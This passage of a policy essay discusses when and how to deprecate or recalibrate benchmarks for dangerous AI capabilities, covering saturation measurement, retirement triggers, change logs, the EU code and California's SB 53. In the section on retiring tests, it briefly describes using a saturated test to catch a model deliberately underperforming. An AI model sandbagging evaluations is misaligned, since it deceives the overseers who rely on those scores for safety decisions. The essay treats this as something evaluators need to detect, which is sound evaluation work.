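San Joaquin and colleagues would normally let a benchmark's developers start its deprecation, because they know it best. Government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups could also deprecate a benchmark without its developers' consent. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a university group has run out of money to maintain its test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to withdraw the test, waits for a fixed period and then deprecates it. Developers could appeal to a named contact, get an answer by a set date, and propose an update instead of deprecation. A board of independent experts would review decisions.

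Whoever deprecates a benchmark would publish a report with:

- the version and the parts affected
- the reasons and the evidence
- a timetable
- an alternative test, if there is one
- instructions for interpreting past results
- any uses still allowed, such as research.

They would mark the benchmark as deprecated wherever it is listed, much as journals mark retracted articles, and would contact its main users directly.

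San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate this with a partly fictional report that describes real flaws in the original SWE-bench and tells users to switch to SWE-bench Verified by November 2025. Three months after that date, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified too. A deprecation report should therefore also state which checks the recommended replacement has passed and when its next check is due.

One of their recommendations would do harm if regulators applied it to danger tests. To speed up retirement, they suggest blocking access to models that developers have tested on deprecated benchmarks. Developers would then have a reason to stop publishing old scores, which readers need to follow trends. It would be enough to forbid developers from citing a deprecated test as evidence that a model is safe.

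### Measuring saturation

Saturation is the easiest of the seven criteria to quantify. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured it in 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. The definition leaves out human performance because models can outscore people and still differ from one another.

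Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores as fractions, and n is the number of questions. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. They have to approximate the uncertainty because few people publish it. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

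The index measures whether a test can rank the leading models. A danger test has a different job, as the invented 40-question virology test with its cut score of 20 shows:

| Best model | Fifth-best model | Saturation index | Could the test still change a safety decision about models this strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 37 | 0.84 (high) | No, all five are past the cut |
| 8 | 6 | 0.95 (very high) | Yes, none has reached the cut |
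| 39 | 25 | 0.05 (low) | No, all five are past the cut |

The index is highest in the one case where the test is still useful for decisions. In this case, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, the models' scores cluster well below the ceiling, and a later advance may separate them again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example. The formula can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so anyone who uses the index should also look at the scores themselves.

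By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count depends heavily on how the uncertainty is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't distort the results. Dividing by n would lower the index in the first row of the table from 0.84 to 0.34, which they call moderate. When they divided by n for all 60 benchmarks, the order barely changed but only 18% stayed in the same band, so the order is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

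### Which tests last longer

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula includes the number of questions. If the virology test had 160 questions instead of 40 and the models got the same percentages, its index would fall from 0.84 to 0.71. Making tests longer is still sound advice, because a longer test can detect smaller differences.

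Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but they can still become saturated. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation, and Claude Fable 5 has since come close to a perfect score on the benchmark's first version.

Several popular precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and questions written from templates did no worse than others. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average.

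Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from keeping questions private, but only four of their benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Evaluators still have good reason to keep tests for dangerous capabilities private, because secrecy protects against leaks even if it doesn't delay saturation.

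### What benchmark builders do in practice

Maintaining a test takes work, and many builders don't do it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities or companies, for about an hour each, between November 2025 and January 2026. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, not dangerous capabilities. The researchers recruited the five mostly through their own networks. Five interviews can reveal problems, but not how common they are.

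Three of the five participants described saturation as a common reason for dropping a benchmark, but only one regularly updated his own. He believed that a question was spoiled as soon as he had shared it with anyone, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. One of them had meant to, but never found out whether anyone was using his benchmark. Another had trouble getting the new data he needed.

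Participants who worked in industry said their own safety evaluations didn't use published benchmarks. They relied on internal methods such as red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they changed constantly. Li and colleagues found no established norms for retiring a benchmark and call for universities and companies to agree on some.

If this is typical, a rule that waits for a test's creators to retire it will often fail, so San Joaquin and colleagues are right to let others do it. AI developers could also help by telling an outside test's creators when they base a safety decision on it, and by contributing to its upkeep. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect and pass on this feedback.

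### Triggers for danger tests

None of the seven criteria mentions a decision, but supporting decisions is what danger tests are for. Five triggers would fit them better:

| Trigger | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models have passed the cut score | Leading models score more than twice the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. | Retire it for the lower weapons threshold |
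| No remaining item could change a decision | METR could not set an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5 with its hardest tasks. | Replace it with harder tasks |
| Items have leaked | Models from three companies reproduced details of SWE-bench Verified's tasks or fixes. | Replace it with unseen tasks |
| The score doesn't predict harm | Anthropic's DNA screening test can pass designs that would not work and reject ones that might. | Retire it and treat the ability as unknown |
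| The human baseline has aged | Dyno's RNA task compares models with people who took it as long ago as 2018. | Renorm it with new participants |

Before running a test, a developer can check the second trigger by writing down what it would do at each possible score. Suppose its last model got 39 out of 40 on the virology test, and it expects the next one to get at least 35. If it would apply the same safeguards at every score from 35 to 40, the test can't affect the decision. The developer then needs harder questions if a higher threshold exists, and otherwise it can retire the test for models of this strength.

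Under the fifth trigger, a test needs new norms only if the threshold depends on a comparison with people, not if it represents a fixed skill such as rescuing a virus culture.

When several triggers apply at once, the developer should first address whether the score predicts harm. Anthropic's automated AI research tests were nearly saturated, and they also did not show whether a model could do a junior researcher's ordinary work. Harder coding tasks would have fixed only the saturation.

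### Retiring early or late

An old test remains useful for weaker models. A developer can still use the 40-question test to clear a small, cheap model that scores 8 at full strength, and a government institute can do the same for dozens of open-weight models. Old scores also show trends and provide anchors for linking new tests.

A saturated test can also help detect misleadingly low scores. If every recent model scores 38 or more and a new, generally stronger one scores 25, the most likely explanations are refusals, a software fault or deliberate underperformance. The evaluator should find out which before trusting the model's low scores on any other test.

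The main reason to retire a benchmark early is that its results can mislead readers. A system card with twelve biology scores looks thorough even if none of them could show whether the model has reached the next threshold. Akhtar and Reuel warn that the worst combination is a saturated benchmark with known flaws, because it creates false confidence that the question is settled. Continuing to report an old test also reduces the pressure on the developer to build a new one, and running it takes staff time that could go into its replacement.

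The arguments for retiring tests early are mostly compatible with those for keeping them, because a developer can keep running a test without relying on it. The developer can retire the test from decisions about its strongest models as soon as a trigger applies, and continue running it if that takes few resources. The system card should then list the old scores separately and state which thresholds no current test covers.

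A developer could retire a test just when its scores become alarming. To prevent this, the rules should never let a developer loosen safeguards just because it has retired a test. A developer with no replacement should assume that it can't rule the capability out. Retiring a test early would then put the developer at a disadvantage, which gives it a good reason to start on the next test early.

### Making a recalibration visible

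Suppose the developer of the virology test finds that its marking program rejects correct answers with unusual wording, and writes a more lenient one. It marks three earlier models' answers with both:

| Model | Old marking | New marking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 11 |
| B | 15 | 20 |
| C | 21 | 27 |

The old cut score of 20 lies between models B and C and corresponds to about 26 under the new marking. If the developer sets the new cut at 30, model C, with a new score of 27, falls below it, although it was above the old one. Readers can quickly work out from the table that the threshold has become looser, but they can't tell from the new score and new cut alone.

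The developer should therefore publish four things whenever it changes a test:

1. **A change log.** It gives the version number, the date, and what changed in the questions, marking, tools, token budget, baseline or cut score.
2. **Results from both versions on the same models.** These should include models near the cut.
3. **The old cut score carried over.** If the developer also wants to move the threshold, it should do so as a separate change with its own reasons.
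4. **Reasons dated before the results.** The developer writes down why it is changing the test before it runs the next model on the new version.

Developers are most likely to skip the fourth rule. Sometimes they can't avoid skipping it, because they find a fault only after a surprising score prompts them to look. They should then report that they saw the score before finding the fault, publish the score under both versions, and keep the stricter conclusion until someone outside the company has reviewed the change.

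Some details of tests for dangerous capabilities must stay secret because a list of corrected virology answers, for example, could help an attacker. The developer can give the full log to a government institute or another trusted evaluator and publish only the version number, the general reason for the change and the scores. Together, these measures cover much of what exam publishers are already expected to do under professional standards.

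### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet them. Although the duties are binding, the code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

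A company that signs the code must give the AI Office a report on each model before release. The report covers all relevant evaluation results, how the company scored them and how they compare with human baselines. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, which comes close to stating in advance what would change its mind.

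The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that this argument has become materially weaker. The code's examples include developments that "materially undermine the external validity" of past evaluations, and major improvements in evaluation methods. So a company may have to reassess a model if the test it used to clear the model turns out to have errors in its answer key, or if someone publishes a much better test. Each update needs a version number, a date and a change log that explains how and why the report changed. The code requires the same for changes to the company's safety framework.

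These change logs cover updates to one model's report or to the framework, but developers often change a test between one model and the next. The new model gets a new report, so if the framework doesn't name the test, developers don't have to record the change in either log. The code also doesn't require them to run old models on the new version of the test or to carry over old cut scores.

Saturation could also weaken one of the code's exemptions. A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. On a saturated test, a far more capable model could meet that condition. The benchmarks must be state of the art, and the company must know of no other reason to think the risk is greater, so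 an honest company shouldn't gain the exemption this way. Explicitly banning saturated tests from this comparison would be safer.

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that providers don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices that would not dictate how companies make them. Her complaint is largely right about disclosure to the public, but somewhat too strong for companies that have signed the code, which must keep track of key decisions and explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed.

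### What California requires

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. The duties below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They do not cover a model that reaches the same ability with less computing.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds and what would make it update the framework. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a "material modification", publish the new version with a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define that term. Rewording a threshold would probably count, but replacing a test that is not named in the framework might not. Anthropic's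 policy, for example, does not name its tests. The 30-day window also lets a developer publish its reasons after seeing the new model's results.

With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't require the developer to mention that a test has changed since the last model, or to publish scores from both versions of the test.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A chart might count as misleading if it joined model C's score of 21 under the old marking to a later model's 27 under the new marking, as if the later model were more capable. But the developer would have a defence if it drew the chart in good faith and the comparison was reasonable under the circumstances.
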